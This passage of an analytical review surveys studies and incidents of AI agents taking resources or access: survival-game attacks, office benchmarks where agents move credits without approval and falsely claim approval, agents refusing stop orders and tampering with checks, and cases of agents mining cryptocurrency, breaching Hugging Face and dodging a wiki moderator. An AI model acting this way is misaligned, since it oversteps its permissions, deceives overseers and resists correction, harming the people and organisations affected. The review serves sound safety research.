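Instrumental reasoning doesn't explain this well, since an agent that has enough to reach its goal gains nothing by taking more. Poor arithmetic may explain some of it. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent called its 16 units "dangerously low" on turn 5, when about 9 would have lasted to the end. An agent that misjudges what it needs can do as much harm as one that wants everything, but better planning might be enough to correct the error.

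Poor planning also hurt the agents that obeyed the rule. Fewer than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents survived when power was scarce. Judging by the reported totals, these agents used up the whole battery, so they must have divided it unevenly.

### A shared fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a shortage that agents can cause themselves. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. Starting from a full lake, the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they keep taking more, the stock shrinks and eventually collapses.

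The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, averaged over the fishery and two equivalent settings with grazing and pollution. Most other models never did, and several exhausted the resource in the first month. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

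Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. Agents did much better with a reminder of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The reminder also included the safe limit, so it helped with the arithmetic as well as appealing to fairness. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery and that small ones failed without the reminder. It also found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more sustainably.

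Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harder version with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a month, or 35 in total, and leaves the game for good if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved:

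| Sustainable monthly catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 32.5, with just enough surplus early on to cover the gap | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 28, enough for four agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The agents' own laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, though the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. They had almost no effect when fish were scarce. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6% of laws whose preview named the victim. In the worst setting, giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly by letting all five agents stay.

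Overfishing early and then refusing to accept the consequences contributed more to these groups' failure than fighting did. The problem persisted with newer models, but the harder rules mean their results cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's.

### Crowding without aggression

Agents can also waste a scarce resource because they all reason the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 16 agents one job each and two servers to run them on. Server A could handle six jobs per round after recovering from a failure, and server B could handle two. An out-of-date status report still listed A as unavailable.

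In one test, nine agents each had a job to send to either A or B, with one round left and a record showing that A was working again. When the instructions also explained that A could recover and would then stay up, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in all 24 groups. Six jobs succeeded, three failed, and B went unused. Each agent had a two in three chance of success at A, but any one agent could have switched to B and been certain to succeed. All five models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, helped agents running two of the models spread out.

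However, differences between agents do not always help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that mixing different models made overload worse when resources were scarce. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or did harm depended on the capacity available per agent.

Real markets could have the same problem if thousands of firms used copies of the same few models. If their agents all tried to book battery storage on the same afternoon, they could leave a city short, even if each sought only a little. This resembles the scenario of many agents with modest goals more closely than the attack experiments do, though wasting a server slot falls far short of gaining lasting control.

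### Whether the models are playing a part

An attack in a game shows that a model will attack in at least one setting, but not how often agents would take resources when doing real work. The researchers gave the agents a short list of actions that included attacking or stealing, nobody supervised them, and the energy was only a number. The attack experiment and DECIDE-SIM also used models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

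Another explanation for the attacks is that the models may have been playing desperate survivors in a story. Language models learn to continue text, and a prompt about starving creatures that can kill one another reads like the opening of a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt adds to this impression by using the words "die" and "kill", listing each agent's parent and descendants, and asking for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". They found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but the other cues remained.

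If models are role-playing, changing the story should change their behaviour even when the agents have just as much to gain. GPT-4o's attacks mostly stopped when the sentence about a game gave it reason to see the situation as play, which fits this explanation. Masumori and Ikegami draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same result, that the attacks under the original prompt may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The sentence might also have made the model suspect it was being tested and behave better. Six trials per prompt are too few to tell which explanation is right.

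DECIDE-SIM provides stronger evidence. Mohammadi and Yavari added two short directives to the prompt, telling agents that they feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. In the scarce setting, with the rules and the supply of power unchanged, Gemini 2.0 Flash's violations fell from 36.0 to 8.5 per run, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 20.8. An agent acting only to survive would have had no reason to respond to these directives.

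Rehm found an even larger effect by asking agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group. When the lake could not feed everyone, 34% accepted their own removal. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Agents could read these notes as instructions about what to value, so an agent sincerely following its instructions would also have changed its vote. When fish were plentiful, acceptance under the different notes differed by no more than 9 percentage points, so the agents were responding to whether their removal would help anyone as well as to the wording. Role-play alone could explain this only if the agents were playing characters who understood the fishery.

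Training data about AI users may also affect how models behave in such games. *Social Priors* (2026) describes an experiment that trained some models on prosocial descriptions of AI users and others on antisocial ones, then put them in the GovSim fishery. The paper concludes that such descriptions shape how models trust and cooperate.

Role-play probably explains much of what language models do in these games, but it can't explain the results from Gathering, where agents that had never been trained on text still learned to remove their rivals. If developers train future agents by trial and error on tasks that reward taking from others, the agents could learn to do so without imitating anyone.

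Even if the agents were role-playing, their behaviour could still do harm. An agent playing a ruthless trader spends real money if someone has connected it to a bank account. But role-play would change where we should expect trouble. Games full of hunger and death would exaggerate how often agents grab resources in ordinary jobs, while a job that resembled a survival story, with a shrinking budget and a threat of replacement, could trigger the behaviour.

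A better experiment would vary the story and the incentives separately. Researchers could keep the numbers from the two-agent test but describe the energy as a storage quota and death as the end of a session. They could also keep the survival story but make attacking useless. If the attack rate changed with the incentives, the agents would probably be reasoning about resources, and if it changed with the story, they would probably be role-playing. None of these studies fully separates these explanations, although tests built around ordinary office and server work remove much of the survival story.

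## Tests of agents doing ordinary office and server work

AI agents doing simulated office and server work seldom take resources or access that the rules forbid. They do so far more often when they have no approved way to finish the job, and a shortage can leave them without one. In these tests, which involve no starvation or killing, an agent gets a job to do on a computer, documents in the simulated workplace set out the rules, and researchers check afterwards what the agent did.

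### A team that runs out of credits

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven office and server jobs. Each job has an approved procedure and a shortcut that the instructions don't mention but the agent can find by looking around. At the end of each run, a program inspects the simulated workplace to check whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut. Ten models from seven developers attempted every job three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs.

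Two of the jobs involve a shortage. In the first, a team is running out of cloud computing credits, and its customers will soon get slower service. The agent can scale down the team's own services and request an extension. It can also move credits from another team, although the rules require the finance department's approval. In the second, the agent has to submit an AI training run before a deadline, using graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It can ask for more quota or higher priority on its own account, or submit the run under a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it.

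According to the project page for *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut in 37 of the 240 budget runs (15.4%) but in 4 of the 240 GPU runs (1.7%). So a shortage alone doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. The shortcuts themselves may explain the difference. Moving credits between two teams in one company solves the problem immediately and looks easy to reverse, while using someone else's account looks more like impersonation.

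Across all seven jobs, agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Each took the shortcut in about 17% of its runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Of the 86 cases, 73 came from the budget job and two others, in which agents overrode a maintenance pause or interfered with a scheduled shutdown.

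Most of these agents had seen the rule before taking the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the logs of the 86 cases, 3 of which looked like scoring errors. In 74 of the other 83, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the rule or marked the limits of the job. Some agents also misreported what they had done. One falsely told its users that finance had approved a transfer, but a false report doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone.

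### When the approved route is closed

The eight variants keep the jobs the same and change the circumstances. The counts below follow from the totals and differences in the paper:

| Variant | Is the shortcut allowed? | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4 (1.9%) |
| Agent is told of monitoring | No | 6 (2.9%) |
| Success is critical | No | 4 (1.9%) |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | No | 3 (1.4%) |
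| Rules are vague | Unclear | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut is permitted and useful | Yes | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut is permitted but useless | Yes | 1 (0.5%) |
| Approved route is blocked | No | 37 (17.6%) |

In 18 of the 86 cases the shortcut was permitted, so these are not violations, and the 14 cases under vague rules are debatable. Excluding the three variants that produced these cases leaves 54 cases in 1,050 runs, again 5.1%. But 37 of those 54 come from the blocked variant. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the approved procedure could still succeed, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%.

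The two permitted variants offer some of the best evidence so far that current agents take extra resources for instrumental reasons. They differed only in how useful the shortcut was, and the number of cases fell from 17 to 1 when it was less useful. In the DECIDE-SIM simulation, by contrast, several models kept drawing on a forbidden power grid even though they already had more than they needed.

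Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical made no difference. This matters for an unintended takeover because shortages block approved routes: a request for more quota or money fails when none is left. Agents that almost always follow the rules when resources are plentiful might break them more often in a shortage, even if nobody put them under more pressure or changed their goals.

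Two runs of the budget job show the choice an agent then faces. In both, the team had no credits left, a projected shortfall of 900 credits, and about six hours before its service slowed down. Scaling down cut the shortfall to 500, and an extension would take 72 hours. GPT-5.5 reported that 500 credits were still missing, said that a transfer needed finance's approval, and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, moved 500 credits from the analytics team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later, which a busy manager might consider the better result.

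Most agents behaved more like GPT-5.5, since 173 of the 210 blocked runs ended without the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that the effect depends on the particular jobs, because an agent needs the skill to get round the block as well as the inclination. A rough estimate from these figures is that an agent would take the shortcut in about 3.5% of all its jobs if shortages blocked a tenth of them, and in nearly 10% if shortages blocked half.

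Moving credits from the analytics team also passes the shortage on. If that team had an agent too, and its own approved route was blocked, it might take credits from a third team. Suppose every agent in this position takes from the next with probability p. One shortage then leads to an average of

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

transfers. At the average blocked rate of 17.6%, that is about 0.2, so most shortages stop with the team that first had them. At 72% it is 2.6. The two Gemini models reached 72% (13 of 18 runs) when the researchers repeated the blocked variant on the three jobs with the most cases. All these experiments had one agent at a time, so whether shortages would spread like this among many agents is unknown.

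The same follow-up tried three simple remedies: a reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the instructions, and an official way to record that the job was blocked, which counted as finishing it. Each cut the number of cases from 13 to 4 in 18 runs. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a reduction makes sense, because an agent that can finish by reporting failure has less reason to use the shortcut. One agent still used the shortcut, completed the job, and then filed the report as well.

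### System administrators with more access than they need

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents seek power when their tasks don't require it. The researchers put agents in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance, configuration and security tasks in a row. The agents had enough access to do far more than the tasks required, and the researchers counted whatever they did beyond the tasks. Seven models each worked through the ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

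An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the logs and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. With the judge's mistakes corrected, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with every other model below 2%. The overall 1.4% is close to the 2.0% from *Instrumental Choices* for jobs with a clear rule and an open route, although the two studies count different things.

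The judge also scored each kind of behaviour from 0 to 1. Unauthorised changes to the computer or the scope of the task had the highest average, 0.024, followed by acquiring resources at 0.009. Resisting shutdown, gaining unneeded privileges and hiding actions averaged about 0.003 each.

Some of this was confusion. Agents could see the names of the tasks still waiting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finished one task, started the next before receiving instructions, and invented the requirements. Azarm and colleagues call this hallucination and say the model's power-seeking rate would be lower without it. That is a fair point about the model's motives, but an agent that mistakenly takes on extra work can use up a shared resource just as fast as one that deliberately seeks the resource.

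To check that their method could detect power-seeking, the researchers ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should certainly appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges, expand its role and keep going when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. Missed blatant cases therefore can't explain a low rate in the main experiment, but the control doesn't show how well the judge detects subtle ones.

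The human reviewers first checked 51 of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless and found no mistakes. They then checked an unreported number of others and assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749. Finding no mistakes in 51 tasks is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, which would mean more than 150 missed cases. The further checks make that many misses unlikely, but the true rate could be well above 1.4%.

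In two of the four conditions, the instructions warned agents that they would be terminated if fewer than 70% of the automated checks on their work passed. If agents sought power to protect themselves, this threat should have led them to do so. The raw rate of flagged tasks was 1.0% (7 of 700) with the threat alone and 2.0% (14 of 700) without it, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in five. When the instructions said that someone would review the work for shortcuts, the rate was 2.1% with or without the threat.

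Some models changed under threat in ways the average does not show. Claude Opus 4.6 more often went back to repair earlier tasks, and openly wrote that it wanted to get above 70%. GPT-5.2 more often passed the checks by tampering with them or faking the result. An operator would probably welcome the repairs, which shows how hard it is to distinguish self-preservation from diligence.

Difficulty had a clearer effect than the threat. Power-seeking appeared in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, and the pattern held when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts also give an agent more chances to overstep, and Gemini's confusion may explain part of the increase. Still, this pattern and the results from the blocked jobs both suggest that agents overstep more often when the ordinary way of working fails than when they face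 a threat.

Agents resisted being stopped much more often than they acquired resources. Partway through some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert that ordered the agent to abandon its work and included a code the agent had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues treat the alerts as legitimate and count the refusals separately from power-seeking. The agents had some reason to refuse, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. Claude argued that an attacker might have stolen the code, and a careful human administrator might also have asked for proof. Even so, an agent is difficult to control if it can't tell a real stop order from a fake one.

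### Why the survival games gave higher rates

GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in five of six trials in the grid with no food. No office or server test with neutral instructions has an average rate close to that. Another set of experiments helps to explain the difference, because it combines realistic computer work with instructions that encourage conflict.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. In a quarter of the cases, the agent competes with another program or agent for resources such as memory or a shared quota. The agent fails a case if it takes the harmful action and a monitoring model doesn't notice. Qwen3.5-27B, the model whose results they break down, failed 48% of the competition cases and 32% of all cases. But the instructions steered it toward the harmful actions.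 In one case, they listed shutting down rivals among the usual ways to compete for limited resources.

| Study | What the agent faced | How often it took or did what it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | The only energy in reach belongs to a neighbour | 0–83% of trials, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | A rival for memory or quota, and instructions that encourage conflict | 48% of cases, for one model |
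| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | An ordinary job with the approved route blocked | 17.6% of runs |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | An ordinary job with a clear rule and an open route | 2.0% of runs |
| Azarm and colleagues | Ordinary tasks that need no extra power | 1.4% of tasks |

The agent's alternatives explain part of the gap. In the grid, an agent that left its neighbour alone had nowhere to find energy, whereas in most of the office jobs it could succeed by following the procedure. Removing that option raises the rate from about 2% to nearly 18%, a large increase, but most models remain well below the highest rates in the games.

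The instructions probably explain much of the rest. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested agents in four realistic settings where they could covertly gain resources, protect themselves or guard their goals. Elstner reports in a summary of the work that agents almost never did so, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so 3% of the time in one setting. Adding text written to make the agents more independent and goal-driven could produce high rates of this behavior, but text copied from the instructions of commercial agents rarely did.

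Tests that apply heavy pressure fit the same pattern. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 experiment with 16 models, some models resorted to blackmail or leaked company secrets when this was "necessary to pursue their goals". *PropensityBench* gives agents simulated dangerous tools in 5,874 scenarios and adds pressures such as scarce resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe risky choices in these scenarios as frequent. Both experiments show what models can be pushed into doing, but they don't measure how often agents would misbehave on an average working day.

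The rates also use different units. *SysAdmin* reports a rate per task, and each run has ten tasks. If cases occurred independently, 1.4% per task would mean about 13% of runs contained at least one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.6% would mean about 44%. Cases probably cluster in a few runs, so the real figures are likely to be lower. Even so, much of the contrast with the games would disappear if every study counted whole sessions.

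The office and server tests used newer models than the survival games, and developers may have trained them to respect limits more reliably. Nobody ran the same models through both kinds of test, so the difference in results could come from the models, the setting or both. Gemini models, however, had some of the worst results in the grid, in DECIDE-SIM and in both workplace benchmarks, and were the only exception in Elstner's summary. This suggests that the results partly reflect how a developer trains its models. The pattern is only a tendency, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of just 0.8% in *SysAdmin*.

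### What 5% means over millions of tasks

A rate of 5% is far too high as a forecast for real work, because nearly every job in *Instrumental Choices* contained a shortcut worth taking and most real tasks don't. If that rate did hold and companies gave agents 10 million tasks a day, the agents would take 500,000 forbidden shortcuts daily.

If 1 task in 100 offered such a shortcut, agents would meet 100,000 shortcuts a day. If they took 2.0% of them, that would be 2,000 a day. If a shortage then closed the approved route in all those tasks, they would take 17.6%, or 17,600. Most of these actions would be small, such as moving a few hundred credits between two teams, and someone could correct them the next morning. But they would not be spread evenly, because copies of one model facing the same shortage might all draw on the same reserve.

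A model with a perfect test record could still contribute to an unintended takeover. GPT-5.5 had no cases in 168 runs, but a true rate of up to about 1.8% is consistent with that result. At that rate, 100,000 opportunities a day would lead to about 1,800 shortcuts a day. Researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a case to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Doing 30,000 runs would be affordable, at roughly $5,400. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the cost of repeating their whole experiment at around $300, or 18 cents a run. Making the runs resemble real work is much harder. Their agents served no live users, had no colleagues, and stopped after one short job. The tests also mostly end before anyone can object to what an agent took.

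### How far the results reach

Uuk and colleagues asked the same question of earlier research. They graded 19 studies on whether each one measures the property it is meant to measure, covers all the important sides of that property, and gives a result that would hold outside the test (external validity). The studies deal with eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, pursuing the wrong goal after training, persuasion, exploiting flaws in a reward, self-preservation, awareness of one's own situation, and strategic deception.

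Six of the eight properties were graded "weakly plausible". The evidence on replication was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against it. No study earned the top grade for external validity. The grading involved a good deal of judgement, since all three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, and stricter raters would have called most of the properties "speculative".

The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" hardly applies to agents that take scarce resources, because acquiring resources is not one of the eight properties and the two studies of self-preservation didn't test for it. The review also leaves out passive loss of control. It covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so it includes neither of the workplace benchmarks.

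Uuk and colleagues reached this verdict mainly because the studies had weaknesses, and only occasionally because a model failed to show the property, so the verdict does not mean that the risk is low. They add that influential studies were more likely to get into their sample, and that striking results attract more attention than null results. This would make the evidence for these properties look stronger than it is.

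The workplace benchmarks address some criticisms of earlier tests. One complaint about Anthropic's blackmail scenario is that the model could preserve its goal only through the harmful act, so it may just have been solving the problem in front of it. *Instrumental Choices* addresses this by comparing how models do the same job when an honest route is open and when it is closed. Both benchmarks also test models from several developers. But all their tasks are short and take place on a command line, so they would probably not earn the top grade for external validity either.

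Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could ever responsibly reach that grade for the most dangerous properties, since nobody should let an agent make a real attempt to escape human control. Small-scale resource-taking is a more promising subject. A company could copy its own budgeting or scheduling system, fill the copy with realistic data, and watch what an agent does when supplies run low.

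### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of a real workplace would have a problem if the agent could tell that it was a copy. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a low rate in every benchmark and a higher one in use. Suppose a model recognises a fraction s of its test runs and always behaves well in those. The true rate is then

measured rate / (1 − s).

A measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 10% if the model recognises half of its tests, and to 50% if it recognises 90% of them. This formula leaves a measured rate of zero unchanged, but that zero rests on very few informative runs if the model recognises nearly every test.

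Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their logs and found 11 runs, out of 1,680, in which a model clearly mentioned being tested. The agent took the shortcut in only one of them. In another, a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote that breaking the rules would mean failing "an alignment test". Most of the clear cases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro when the approved route was blocked, so the already high rate of shortcuts in blocked jobs may be an underestimate.

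Eleven is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the researchers couldn't read the encrypted reasoning that some developers' models produce. Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to behave differently. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, models scored an average of 0.71 out of 1 for working out what stage of development they were in and whether monitoring software was present, but only around 0.2 for acting on such knowledge by hiding their abilities or sabotaging the monitor.

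A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work because it thinks it is being examined, or worse because it thinks it is in a game, as some models perhaps did in the survival simulations. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know how often a model suspects a test and how it then behaves, and the most cautious models provide the least evidence of either.

One partial solution is to compare a model's behaviour across circumstances and rely less on absolute rates. If the model is equally suspicious in two variants of a test, the difference in its behaviour still shows what influences it. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, extends this approach by estimating statistically how 12 features of an environment change unsanctioned behaviour. But a blocked route can itself look like a trap, and then the model's suspicion changes along with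 the circumstances. Records of agents in real jobs don't depend on a convincing imitation, but they lack the matched comparisons needed to explain why an agent acted as it did.

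## Incidents in which agents took more than they were given

AI agents have taken computing power, access and people's time that nobody had given them, in some cases from outside companies and volunteers. In the best-documented cases, the agents were writing code, taking a hacking test or looking things up online. People regained control each time. None of these cases began with a shortage of resources, though the agents sometimes left less for others.

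### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent built by developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring, and they coincided with the agent using tools and running code.

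The agent had diverted some of the training system's GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the system. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the developers to legal trouble. They later added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. In their account, they don't say how much computing power was lost or how the mining stopped.

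The developers report that no prompt had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency and that its task did not require it. Some press accounts claimed that the agent mined to get more computing power for the task, but mining itself uses computing power. It could have helped only if the agent had spent the proceeds on more computing power, and the developers describe no such purchase.

ROME's developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, but mining that served no further goal isn't instrumental in Omohundro's or Bostrom's sense. The incident therefore shows that a trained agent can take a scarce resource without being told to, but it is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. Perhaps the agent was trying out commands, as agents do in trial-and-error training, and some happened to be harmful. That would fit the irregular timing of the violations, but the developers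 left a systematic investigation to later work.

### A hacking test that spread to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead left one another messages in an internal service for installing software, and exploited security flaws in that service to reach the internet.

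Three outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

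According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a cloud application run by another company's customer and used it as a base. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the software service offline. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

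Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. The next day, it linked the attack to its agents. It found no effect on its customers' data. It then restricted access to the model responsible for most of the attack and delayed some of its training runs.

Human intervention may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was.

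### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and finding forbidden shortcuts, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

Persistence was the other main cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

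Agents also adopted goals from one another. One paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the right answer, which they had worked out from public information. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. In METR's assessment, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring, and less to steal answers. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several:

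| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the third row is roughly right, two thirds of the agents showed interest in access that might be useful later, which is much closer to instrumental convergence than ROME's mining was.

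However, concern for their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training that allowed agents to work together.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way but never strayed from it. The agents' reasoning, published later, partly contradicts this, since one agent noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

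Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. In a passage that Globaia quotes, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents were willing to take what they had no right to and were quite skilled at getting it, but they were bad at keeping it. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. It is less reassuring that the agents only wanted a good score, because an unintended takeover doesn't require any larger ambition.

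OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that restoring ChatGPT's instructions and software setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also estimates its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards, so these figures come from OpenAI's own analysis.

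### A wiki that became a message board

Other OpenAI agents had already taken over part of a public website. The researchers who discovered this, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, think the agents' task was to look things up online. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post and used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, to share answers and tips on cheating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months.

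The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and began cleaning up. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Visitors who appeared to come from OpenAI had looked at the wiki just before the activity stopped, so the researchers think the company shut the agents down.

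The main harm was to the moderator, who spent tens of hours deleting pages, according to Business Today (2026). The agents had taken this person's time as well as space on the wiki. The backup pages are the most worrying part of the case because the agents used them to work around a person's objection. This was active loss of control, though on a tiny scale and over a website that hardly anyone used.

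The public learned of the case only because independent researchers, who told Reuters about their search, went looking for signs of unauthorised agents in late August. OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters published the story. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Many of these finds are unconfirmed, and nobody has traced most of the new sites to a company.

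### A catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same number after the July attack.

METR scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its assignment, and for deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model then ranks the incidents within each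 tier. For overreach, it considers how hard the same feat would be for a person, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would be to discover.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

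The Hugging Face attack makes that conclusion less comforting. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

These scores don't show how many incidents involved gaining resources or permissions. An agent that used a colleague's password could get the same overreach score as one that tampered with a test. Counting the cases most relevant to a takeover would mean classifying each entry by what the agent gained.

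### Why the cases give no general rate

Case reports prove that a behaviour occurs. ROME's developers were not looking for cryptocurrency mining, and nobody had given the agent a survival story that it might have been acting out. But a list of cases can't show how often agents overreach unless we also know how many times they ran. The 44 incidents would mean a rate of about 1 in 23,000 if they came from a million runs, or about 1 in 23 million if they came from a billion. Unreported cases would raise either rate.

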